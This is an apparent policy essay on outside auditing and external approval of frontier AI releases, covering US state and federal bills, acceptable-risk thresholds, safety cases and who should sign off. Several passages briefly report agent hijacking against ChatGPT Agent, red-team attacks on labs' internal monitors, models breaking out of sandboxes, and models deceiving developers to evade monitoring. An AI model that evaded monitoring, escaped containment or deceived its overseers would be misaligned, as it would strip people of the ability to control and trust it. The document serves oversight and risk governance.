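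The auditor checks whether a control operates as the company intended. If a company intends its monitor to review one conversation in a thousand and the monitor does so, the control is operating as intended, even if a dangerous user would probably escape notice. The auditor therefore does not decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The findings go to the board committee, which has to ensure that the company corrects any problems. The clause on the auditor does not mention publishing the findings.

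Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The signatories are to meet regularly to agree on standards. Until they agree, each company can choose its own auditor and decide what the audit covers. OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord.

### State laws

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish its safety policy and follow it, and the state can seek a penalty if it does not. The developer must also disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but it does not have to use any. The outside check therefore comes from a state official, who compares the developer's conduct with its own policy, and the act sets no limit on residual risk.

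New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Decoder classes it as a transparency bill, along with California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. Lawfare reports that the New York and California acts apply to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. In New York, too, officials will mostly check what developers have written about themselves.

Illinois SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor needs a standard to compare the company with, and in a transparency law the natural one is the company's published policy. Such an audit should reveal whether the company followed its policy, but it would not show whether the policy was adequate. It may also come months after a risky launch.

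Two other California bills concern outside auditors and certifiers. As proposed in 2025, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest. This would make auditors more trustworthy, but the bill would not set how much risk they should allow. SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, with each body using its own plan for keeping risk acceptable. These bodies would come closer to judging the residual risk, but certification would be voluntary, so a developer that expected to fail could launch without it.

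The table sorts the arrangements that had begun by late 2026. In the EU, the Commission has stronger powers after a launch, but the outside evaluators that the Code of Practice requires cannot refuse a launch either.

| Arrangement | See | Test | Publish | Refuse a release | What the outsider judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI | Models, often before release | Yes | Some results | No | Capabilities and weaknesses |
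| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | Internal documents and interviews | Mostly reviews existing evidence | Yes | No | Whether the company's argument about risk is sound |
| METR inside Anthropic | Nearly everything the risk teams see | Yes | Yes, with narrow redactions | No | Practices, incidents and level of risk |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrow review | Limited | With approval | No | Chemical and biological risk |
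| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Yes | Yes, with redactions and limits on interviews | No | Four claims about subversion |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and checkpoints from one training run | Yes | Reports planned | No | Misaligned behaviour in that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and tests | Yes | Nothing on internal-only models | No | Quality of the company's alignment tests |
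| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models | Yes | Some findings | No | Problems that arise in training |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Not specified | Assesses the controls | Reports to the board | No | Whether controls work as the company intends |
| State officials under SB 53 | The developer's disclosures | No routine testing | The developer publishes | No | Whether the developer follows its own policy |

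### What outside findings have changed

The best-documented change concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software for its user and was already on sale when CAISI examined it in July 2025. CAISI had seen the system early, but it found two new security flaws while testing the released version. At first it thought attackers could not exploit them, but it then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent had access to and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents this as an example of outside testing that led to quick fixes.

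Outsiders have also found weaknesses in the systems that developers use to monitor their own models. METR reported on 26 March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. On 22 October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The findings gave both companies specific weaknesses to fix.

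Delayed releases are harder to trace to an outsider. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. It announced a pause in training on August 18, eight days before METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so the published findings cannot have caused the pause. Private advice may have influenced that decision or others. A company that postpones a launch has little reason to credit an evaluator, and the evaluator may have promised confidentiality.

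That investigation also shows that outsiders may get little time, which makes even full access less useful. According to Mother Jones, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent two days on site, then returned twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement than human researchers.

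### A weak policy, followed perfectly

Suppose a developer's policy requires staff to test every new model on 50 hacking tasks before launch and to add extra safeguards if it solves more than 45. The next model solves 41, the chief executive approves the release, and the company publishes its report on time.

Suppose a developer's policy accepts a model that can solve 41 of 50 test tasks. An auditor spends a month inside the company and finds that the staff ran every task and recorded the scores correctly, and that the right person signed. A model with that score might still be able to break into the networks of most small hospitals. Even an auditor who suspects this would have to report full compliance, because the policy treats that level of skill as acceptable.

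The result might change if the auditor also had to compare the policy with those of other developers. If the others required extra safeguards after 25 tasks, the auditor could report that this threshold was unusually high. But if every developer had chosen 45, the auditor would find nothing unusual. The auditor needs a limit from outside the industry, or the authority to set one, to say that 41 is too many. An aviation inspector who finds an airline's risk matrix too lenient can refuse to accept its safety management system.

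Auditing a company against its own policy also gives it a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to 20 precise tests can fail on any of them, but it could hardly fail on a commitment to "appropriate testing". A company that expects an audit may therefore make its policy vaguer, which would leave the public worse informed.

A company can also change a promise before anyone checks it. In September 2023, Anthropic said it would define the fourth level of its safety standards by the time it reached the third. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force lacked the detailed fourth-level warning tests that the original had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was out of date, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked,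 and that the current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

An auditor using Anthropic's May 2025 policy could have found no breach on this point, while one using the 2023 text would have had to report one. Anthropic had reasons for the revision and documented it, so the auditor need not have accused anyone of dishonesty. But readers of a clean audit would want to know that the company had dropped a requirement before the release it would have applied to. An auditor can tell them this only if the audit includes comparing successive versions of the policy.

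### Graded levels of assurance

Defenders of process audits can answer that judging residual risk well requires first establishing what a company does. If staff skipped a test or left a monitor switched off, the risk estimate is wrong, and an audit of whether the company kept its own promises could discover that. Such audits also give outsiders practice in handling confidential material and companies a reason to keep proper records.

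*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes building on this start by having auditors verify a company's claims and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and uses models internally. The auditor of the developer with the 45-task threshold could then criticise the policy as well as check that staff had followed it.

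The four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the organisation. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the highest that current practice reaches. They recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon. The third and fourth are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A clean result today therefore depends partly on the company's honesty with the auditor, and readers could judge how much if the audit's level were published.

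An audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to state its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

The proposal's safeguards for auditors' independence include disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop a company from seeking out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators and negotiate different terms with each. Some contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from it, but the safeguards would restrict auditors as well as developers.

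The case for starting with process audits is persuasive as long as another step follows. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". A company can show a clean audit to customers, insurers and legislators, who may take it to mean that the model is safe and see less need for anything stricter. The simplest protection is for every audit report to state which standard the auditor used and who wrote that standard.

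Amodei has asked for more than voluntary review. In June, The Decoder reported, he called for a government agency that could block dangerous models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists testing and auditing separately from embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Neither auditing nor embedded evaluation replaces a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Even an audit at the fourth level could establish that a developer had described its model's dangers honestly and followed every rule without settling whether the public should have to bear those dangers.

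## Should someone other than the developer accept the risk?

An auditor who shows that a developer was honest about a model's dangers has not settled who may decide that the public should live with them. At present the developer decides. The argument for external sign-off has four premises:

- The people exposed to the risk did not agree to it.
- The developer gains from going ahead and would bear little of the loss.
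- An outside body could judge the risk well enough.
- That body's judgement would do more good than its delays and mistakes would do harm.

Either the lack of consent or the conflict of interest might be enough to make the developer the wrong party to decide. But if nobody else can judge the risk, or if waiting for approval does more harm than it prevents, the developer may still be the best party available.

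### Consent

Suppose a gang uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, and patients die because doctors cannot open their records. Unlike a passenger on the mountain airline, who at least chose to fly, the patients may never have used the model or heard of the company that built it.

However, people rarely agree to the risks that others create. Drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission, and if everyone exposed to a technology could veto it, developers could build very little. The patients may also benefit from AI, perhaps through a drug that a model helped to find.

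In *Acceptable Risk*, the psychologist Fischhoff (1994) proposed that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He was trying to protect individuals without giving each of them a veto. His test is much stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds up gains and losses across society and can therefore favour a project that makes many people slightly better off and a few much worse off. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis often answer that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but Fischhoff points out that nobody requires them to.

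He compares a worker who chose to live beside a factory for the cheap housing and easy commute with a child who lives beside the same factory because their parents could not afford to move when it opened. A rule based only on the size of the risk treats them alike. The hospital's patients are more like the child, who did not choose the risk.

Fischhoff would have small panels of ordinary citizens, working rather like juries, set a rule for which trade-offs between risk and benefit are reasonable. Scientists would then estimate the effects of a particular technology and compare them with that rule. He rejects asking everyone about every technology because there are too many people and decisions, and the effects are too complicated for most of us to trace. Anyone whose consent was essential could also hold out for far more compensation than the risk warranted. He doesn't want risk professionals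 to guess what the public would accept either, because their lives and experience differ too much from other people's.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, divides responsibility in a similar way, but for more political reasons. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) calls a risk tolerable when society as a whole is willing to live with it for some benefit and is confident that the risk is worth taking and properly controlled. It adds that this does not mean everyone would agree to have the risk imposed on them. The same idea is central to how ONR, the British nuclear regulator, makes decisions.

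HSE's limits are stricter for people who had less choice about the risk. Its guideline limit on tolerable risk is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have to bear a risk for the good of society.

For accidents that could kill many people at once, HSE based its limit on a public decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial installations stood close to homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged that, after improvements, it was only just tolerable. From this case HSE derived the criterion that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. Engineers could estimate the frequency, but their training gave them no special authority to decide that the neighbours should live with the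 risk.

HSE also recognises that experts may think the controls on a hazard are adequate while the rest of society disagrees. People may doubt that a company will always apply the controls, and experts could investigate whether it will. Or they may doubt that anyone should run the risk at all, and experts can't resolve that doubt by estimating the size of the risk.

The ministers' decision on Canvey Island was still a weak form of consent, because some residents may have disagreed with it. A regulator's decision about AI would be a weaker form, because an attack that a model makes possible could happen in any country, and people in Kenya have no vote over a regulator in Washington or Brussels. Even so, a public body that answers to some of the people at risk has a better claim to decide than a company that answers to its owners.

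The consent argument is strong, but it mainly concerns who sets the limit. A legislature could set a limit for the public and let each developer judge whether its own model was within it. Showing that someone else should judge the individual model also requires a reason to distrust the developer's judgement.

### The developer's self-interest

The developer earns revenue from releasing a model, while most of the people an attack would harm are outside the company. Defenders of self-determination can answer that a disaster would ruin the company's reputation, bring lawsuits, and endanger its staff and their families. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch, so commercial pressure does not always lead to a release.

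Reputation works well as a check on companies when customers can see who caused the harm. Everyone soon knows the airline and the type of aircraft after an air crash, but investigators of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used, or whether they could have carried out the attack without it. Victims who wanted to sue would have the same difficulty.

Even if victims could prove their case, a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is $10 billion, but the company can lose only $50 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million. A $1 billion precaution that removed the danger would be well worth it for society but not for the shareholders. The gap between the two losses grows with the size of the disaster, so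 liability is weakest against the risks that worry people most. It should work much better for smaller harms that courts can trace.

The penalties in disclosure laws don't close this gap. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company the act covers, the maximum first penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

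Competition also weakens voluntary restraint. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its pledge to pause mainly because of its rivals. Even a developer that wants to be careful may decide at each release that the risk looks small enough to accept.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, of the research organisation GovAI, argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that a company has strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once it knows the estimate, which they call motivated reasoning. They argue that fixing a limit in advance makes this harder, but also that a company that cannot change the limit has more reason to produce a low estimate. The best remedy would be for someone competent, with no stake in the launch, to check the estimate.

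### Could an outside body judge the risk?

The developer trained the model, has watched it for months and employs many of the people who understand it best. An outside body would start later, know less and have no agreed standard like the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even a regulator with decades of experience and a published limit can misunderstand what a manufacturer shows it, as happened with the 737 MAX.

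Koessler and colleagues propose a method that does not require a long accident record. They suggest first setting a risk threshold, which is the maximum acceptable likelihood of a harm, then mapping how a model's capabilities could lead to that harm, and using the map to choose the capability threshold and the safeguards.

Suppose a regulator decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 50 people by more than 1 in 10,000. Analysts believe that 100 groups would attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success in a year. They estimate that a model able to find unknown flaws in hospital systems would triple each group's chance. Across the 100 groups, that adds 1 in 500 per year, which is 20 times the limit. If filters and user checks blocked 95% of the model's help, the increase would fall to 1 in 10,000, which is exactly the limit. The ability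 to find such flaws then becomes the capability threshold, and any model that reaches it must have safeguards that are at least 95% effective.

If there were 1,000 such groups, the model would be ten times over the limit even with those safeguards. Because estimates of AI risk are this sensitive to assumptions, Koessler and colleagues described them as highly unreliable in 2024. They recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and let risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. Anthropic uses words such as "very low" without numbers, which suggests that the problem remains.

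The developer probably knows best what the model can do and how often its filters fail, but that is only part of this calculation. An intelligence agency is more likely to know how many groups are trying to misuse the model, and a health ministry is more likely to know how long hospitals can work without their records. A developer working alone has to guess at much of this information, but an outside body could combine it with the developer's results.

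Outsiders have also shown that they can test models. Government testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI then fixed, and METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and independently audit constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier models. New York has set up a centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, to evaluate advanced systems independently. But a body that signs off on a model has to judge whether any serious flaws remain, and showing that none do is harder than finding one.

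An outside body could probably judge a few well-defined dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, well enough to refuse a clearly bad case. It could not yet certify that a model's overall risk is low. The developer cannot do that reliably either, so whoever decides will have to do so without good knowledge of the risk. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, and that claim does not depend on regulators being better at estimating risk.

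### Would approval do more good than harm?

AI models become outdated quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps an index that combines many measures of what language models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for about a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. The median leader has stayed at the top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024. A seven-week review could therefore take up the whole time that a typical leading model is the best available.

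The delay from review would hurt a company less if its rivals had to wait too, since the order of release would stay roughly the same. Reviewers could also shorten the delay by starting during training. But customers, including hospitals that wanted to use a model to find flaws in their own networks, would still get each improvement later.

Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how bad the harm could be and how often reviewers would catch a flaw the developer missed. Assume that one release in 50 has a grave flaw the developer missed, that reviewers catch half of these, and that each week of delay costs society $100 million. A seven-week review then costs $700 million per release and has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a disaster, so it is worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than $70 billion. On these invented numbers, reviewing every model to prevent $1 billion accidents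 would be wasteful, but reviewing to prevent severe harm as OpenAI defines it, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, would be worthwhile. If reviewers caught only one flaw in 20, the break-even point would rise to $700 billion. No one knows the true catch rate, and the result depends on it more than on almost any other number.

Developers beyond the regulator's reach could reduce the benefit further. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best models with openly published weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Some of these open models come from abroad, and a government cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. If a national regulator refused a closed model because of its hacking skills, a similar open model might be available a few months later. Epoch AI's index measures general ability, so the gap in a particular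 dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. Even four months would give software companies time to repair flaws, but that would be a small benefit from a refusal that lasted years.

Another worry is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The FAA's dependence on Boeing for information shows how this can happen without bribery. AI companies also have more expertise than most governments and can offer officials better-paid jobs, and a large developer can afford a costly approval process that would keep a smaller competitor out. A company that judges its own model is at least as biased as a captured regulator, but the public knows the company is self-interested. A captured regulator would give the company's opinion official standing, and people might trust it more than they should.

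Approval could also make developers less careful. An engineer who expects a government specialist to look for flaws may look less hard, and after an accident the company can point to the certificate. Boeing maintained that the 737 MAX had met the regulations. One answer is to keep the developer responsible for safety whatever the regulator decides. British law puts the duty to protect the public on those who create the risk, and for some severe hazards it also requires them to submit a written safety case to HSE. A developer under a similar law would need both its own good reasons for accepting the risk and the regulator's agreement. It is harder to predict whether its engineers would stay as careful, but they would have less reason to if approval excused the company from liability.

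### The case for leaving the decision with developers

One of the best principles for opponents of outside approval comes from Lord Robens, who chaired the review behind Britain's modern law on safety at work. In HSE's summary, the principle is that "primary responsibility for ensuring health and safety should lie with those who create risks". His committee did not believe that more rules and an "ever-increasing army of inspectors" could make workplaces safe. The developer is closest to the hazard and can act on it soonest, so a law that makes it feel less responsible may do harm.

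HSE has made exceptions to the Robens principle. It usually sets objectives and lets companies choose their methods, but some activities, such as running a nuclear power station, need a licence or permission. The principle is therefore a good reason not to require approval for most AI products, but a weaker reason to exempt the few that could cause a catastrophe.

The libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* focuses more on abuse of power. People use AI models to write, argue and find information, so blocking a model can restrict speech in a way that refusing to certify an aircraft does not. Cato fears that an administration could punish a company for a model it considered "too woke" while claiming to act on safety grounds. It complains that the US executive need not publish its reasons or meet any set criteria, and warns that "any sitting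 president could take a model out of the market". US export controls have already led Anthropic to halt access to two models, on 12 June 2026. It restored access on 1 July, after the government had lifted the restrictions.

This objection is serious, but most of it concerns power without rules. A type certificate has published requirements, and the FAA must issue it when the design meets them. In 2026, the United States had less of either protection for AI models. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the government's reviews were truly voluntary as an open question. By October the framework remained unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. A company might have more protection under a law that required approval, limited the grounds for refusal and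 allowed an appeal. Cato is right that such a law would still need firm limits, because a vague power to refuse "unsafe" models could easily extend to political speech.

Anthropic has proposed a narrower power in a draft bill described in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Developers would still decide on their own releases. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, but only for an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control. No other part of the government could suspend a model.

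The draft would answer much of Cato's complaint, since a judge would have to agree. But the government would have to prove that a threat was imminent, while the company held most of the evidence. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent threat to the department within 72 hours, which helps, but a model could still be on sale while officials prepared their case. The company would also be subject to a threshold it had written itself. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would let the government itself halt the deployment of dangerous models. The lawyer Tam notes in *United States* that none of the mandatory federal proposals has become law and that the administration has mostly preferred voluntary, industry-led safeguards.

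Letting developers decide for themselves whether to accept the risk, subject to disclosure and liability, is a sensible rule for the great majority of AI models, because their harms are limited and the company can correct or pay for them. The case for an outside decision is stronger for a model that could plausibly help kill thousands of people, because the company could not pay for the damage and the victims would have had no say in accepting the risk. That case still depends on finding reviewers who would catch enough of what developers miss.

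### Disagreements about facts and about values

Several of these disputes are about facts: how often reviewers would find a grave flaw, how long they would take, how quickly foreign or open models would catch up, whether fear of lawsuits changes launch decisions, and whether approval makes engineers careless. A government could learn something about the first two by having reviewers record before each launch whether they would refuse the model, then comparing their answers with what happened afterwards. This would work better for common failures than for catastrophes, which might not occur during the trial even if the reviewers were right to worry.

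Other disputes are about values. Someone who fears governments more than companies will tolerate riskier releases to avoid giving officials a power they could abuse. Someone who thinks a benefit to millions can justify a risk to people who never agreed to it will set a looser limit than Fischhoff would. People also disagree about whether the developer who wants to proceed or the public who would be exposed should get the benefit of the doubt when nobody can estimate the risk.

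The two kinds are easy to confuse because "the risk is acceptable" sounds like a finding. Two people could agree that a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 50 patients, and agree on how the model would benefit medicine, but still disagree about whether its developer should be allowed to release it, and more testing would not resolve that disagreement.

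## What external sign-off on AI risk would require

Testing cannot determine how much risk the public should bear, so a law has to specify who decides. To make that decision, an outside body would need more than the right to inspect. This table lists ten requirements, and aviation already has a working version of most of them.

| Requirement | Working model in aviation? | What AI would still need |
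|---|---|---|
| Legal bar on proceeding without approval | Yes, the type certificate | A law that creates one |
| Defined trigger | Partly, for new designs and selected changes | Triggers for training and internal use |
| Acceptance criteria published beforehand | Yes, for equipment failures | Criteria for harms that have never occurred |
| Safety case from the developer | Yes, in certification and European air traffic control | Better evidence of how models behave outside tests |
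| Access, and staff able to challenge the case | Yes, though the 737 MAX exposed shortages | Specialists whom developers also want to hire |
| Named decision-maker whose rank rises with the risk | Yes, inside airlines and for some FAA decisions | The same ladder inside an AI regulator |
| Conditions, expiry and withdrawal | Partly, through conditions and groundings | Approval that keeps up with a changing model |
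| Monitoring in use | Yes | A way to follow models that run on other people's computers |
| Appeal | Partly, since the FAA must certify a design that meets the rules | A tribunal that can decide within weeks |
| Liability that stays with the developer | Yes, operators keep their responsibilities | Money for losses larger than the company |

### A legal bar and the moment it applies

If a developer may release a model without an outside body's approval, that body's objection is only advice. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go part of the way toward requiring approval. It would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations unless they joined a Department of Energy testing programme and gave the department what it asked for, which could include the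 training data and the model's weights. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

But the bar on release depends only on whether the developer takes part in the programme, whatever the tests show. If government testers found that a model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, the developer would get a formal report of the risk and could release the model the next day without breaking this law. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan that includes recommended licensing requirements, so the sponsors may intend the testing as a first step.

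The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, has the opposite gap. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's training, release or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but the developer would not need the Secretary's agreement to proceed. If the department's staff missed the danger, the developer could go ahead. If the developer were barred from proceeding without agreement, it would have to answer the reviewers' doubts before earning anything from the model.

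The law also has to specify when approval becomes necessary. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, deploying a model means giving outsiders access to it, so the bill's restriction on deployment would not cover a model that only the developer's own staff use. This omission matters because a model can do damage before its release. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that sandboxes, the closed computing environments where it trains and tests models, were not enough on their own to contain highly capable models. It now thinks frontier training should have no live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes.

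An agency cannot test a model before it exists, but it could examine containment of this kind before a large training run. It could then review the model before employees put it to practical use, and again before release and before any major change.

Both bills use computing power to decide which models they cover, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. If better methods let a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Officials would then need to lower the threshold, but the FRONTIER Act would only let them raise it. A new definition under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would need an act of Congress.

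OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity would reflect improvements in method that a count of operations misses, though a model that predicts text well is not necessarily good at hacking. It makes sense to use a crude measure to select models for testing, and the test results to decide how much approval each model needs.

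### Criteria for harms that have never occurred

Without public criteria for approval, an official could refuse a model because its answers annoyed the government, and a developer would not know what evidence to prepare. Public criteria also let outsiders judge whether an approval means anything.

AI's worst harms have no accident record like the one the airliner limits are based on, and waiting for one would take far too long. If the limit for a particular kind of attack were 1 in 10,000 per year and the true risk were ten times that, or 1 in 1,000, there would still be about a 90% chance of no attack in a century. A few years without an attack after a launch are therefore almost no evidence that the risk is within the limit.

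A legislature, or ministers who answer to one, would therefore have to set the limit on the harm. Technical staff would then turn that limit into tests that a model can fail, using a method like the one Koessler and colleagues propose. Suppose the safeguards have to stop at least 95% of skilled attempts to misuse a model. If testers made 59 independent attempts and none succeeded, they could be 95% confident that the safeguards met the standard. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 would succeed, they would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row.

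The statistics hold only if the test attacks resemble real ones, and real attackers learn from each other. The agency would have to revise its tests as it learned more, and reports of near misses would help. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would report critical safety incidents, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum commentary, points out that three of the four kinds require no harm. One of those three is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. If models that had passed the containment test kept doing this, the agency would know before anyone died that the test was too easy.

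Under the FRONTIER Act's own acceptance criterion, a developer's precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. This test has no intolerable band, meaning a level of risk that is unacceptable whatever the benefits. On a simple reading, a model that brings benefits worth $50 billion a year would pass even with a 4% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $40 billion a year.

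At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill to ban "superintelligence AI" permanently, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under such a ban, no amount of evidence could justify an approval. Setting a fixed limit and weighing benefits and costs only below it would avoid both results.

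Other proposals do not specify the criterion, so companies can endorse them without knowing whether the rules would ever stop them. Senators have discussed requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, but Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). OpenAI's plan for shared thresholds would first check how well people can monitor a model, but it does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass.

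### A safety case and people who can challenge it

The developer has to make a claim that a reviewer can test. Otherwise the agency has to assemble the argument itself from hundreds of documents, as the FAA would have had to do with MCAS. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as applying to deployment "in a given context". The context matters because a model that is safe as a hospital's help desk may be unsafe with unattended access to the hospital's computers.

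A safety case starts with one main claim, such as that releasing a model to the public will not give criminals significant help in attacking hospitals. The developer breaks this into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each:

- filters refuse most requests for such help;
- monitors notice users who get past the filters;
- staff suspend those users before an attack succeeds;
- thieves cannot take the weights and run the model elsewhere.

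A reviewer looks for the claim that is most likely to fail. If the reviewer finds in the developer's records that staff take nine hours to respond to an alert, and a skilled user can finish an attack in two, the third claim is false however good the filters are. Test scores would not have exposed this, because they measure the model and not how quickly the company's night shift responds.

The developer also has to state the assumptions behind its evidence. For example, some monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI notes that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that omits it. If a later version writes down less of its reasoning, the developer's claims about monitoring may no longer hold, even if users notice no difference.

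OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so an agency that demanded a complete one for every model would probably have to reject nearly all models or accept weak arguments. It could start with narrower cases about containment or whether a model can help with cyberattacks, since developers already have some evidence on both. They have much less evidence on whether a model's aims match their own.

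The Nimrod also had a safety case, but the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe. A reviewer therefore needs the power to rerun tests, read the underlying records and question engineers without a manager present. The two American bills would provide fairly strong access. The Energy Department could demand code and weights, and the FRONTIER Act's licensed private reviewers could see unredacted records at any time.

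Staffing is harder to settle. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the dispute in the Senate's talks is over who would run the safety tests. The title of a forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, sums up a common fear about new regulators. Without staff who can recognise a bad argument, the agency would approve whatever safety cases it received.

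### Who signs

A named official in the agency has to sign each approval. If the same official decides everything, either trivial updates wait for the head of the agency or a junior official accepts a catastrophic risk. Aviation organisations avoid both problems internally by requiring more senior people to accept greater risks, and an AI regulator could copy this system with little change.

The FRONTIER Act makes one person, the Secretary of Commerce, responsible for every emergency order. The Secretary must consult the new under secretary for AI security but does not need that official's agreement. This makes it clear who answers for an order, but a politician with no technical training could issue one the specialists oppose or refuse one they recommend. If the department has published methods for judging the risk, a final order must include an assessment that applies them, which gives the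 specialists some influence.

Under OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs, several senior managers review the safety case and each can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Separate vetoes are useful because one worried person can stop the run. However, everyone with a veto is an employee, so the risk is still accepted internally.

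### Approvals that expire and models that change

An approval with no end date can stay in force after its evidence is out of date. The FRONTIER Act sets end dates for restrictions rather than approvals. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days, and a final order lapses after 90 unless the Secretary makes a new finding. This protects developers from a ban that officials forget to lift, but it also means that a suspended model can return if an overworked department misses a deadline. Under external sign-off, the approval would lapse instead, so the developer would have a reason to submit new evidence in time.

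The agency must also be able to withdraw an approval early, which requires that somebody can switch the model off. According to WLRN, a House bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would make developers maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems. Published weights can't be recalled, so the decision to publish them should go to the highest rank at the outset.

Aviation offers the least guidance on changes made after approval. The design of a certified airliner stays much the same until the manufacturer applies to alter it, but a developer may alter a model every few weeks. The same weights can also become more dangerous when someone connects them to new tools. The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem. Its definition of "substantial modification" includes publishing a model's weights or letting customers retrain it, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.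 An emergency order on a model would also cover modified versions of it and, normally, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

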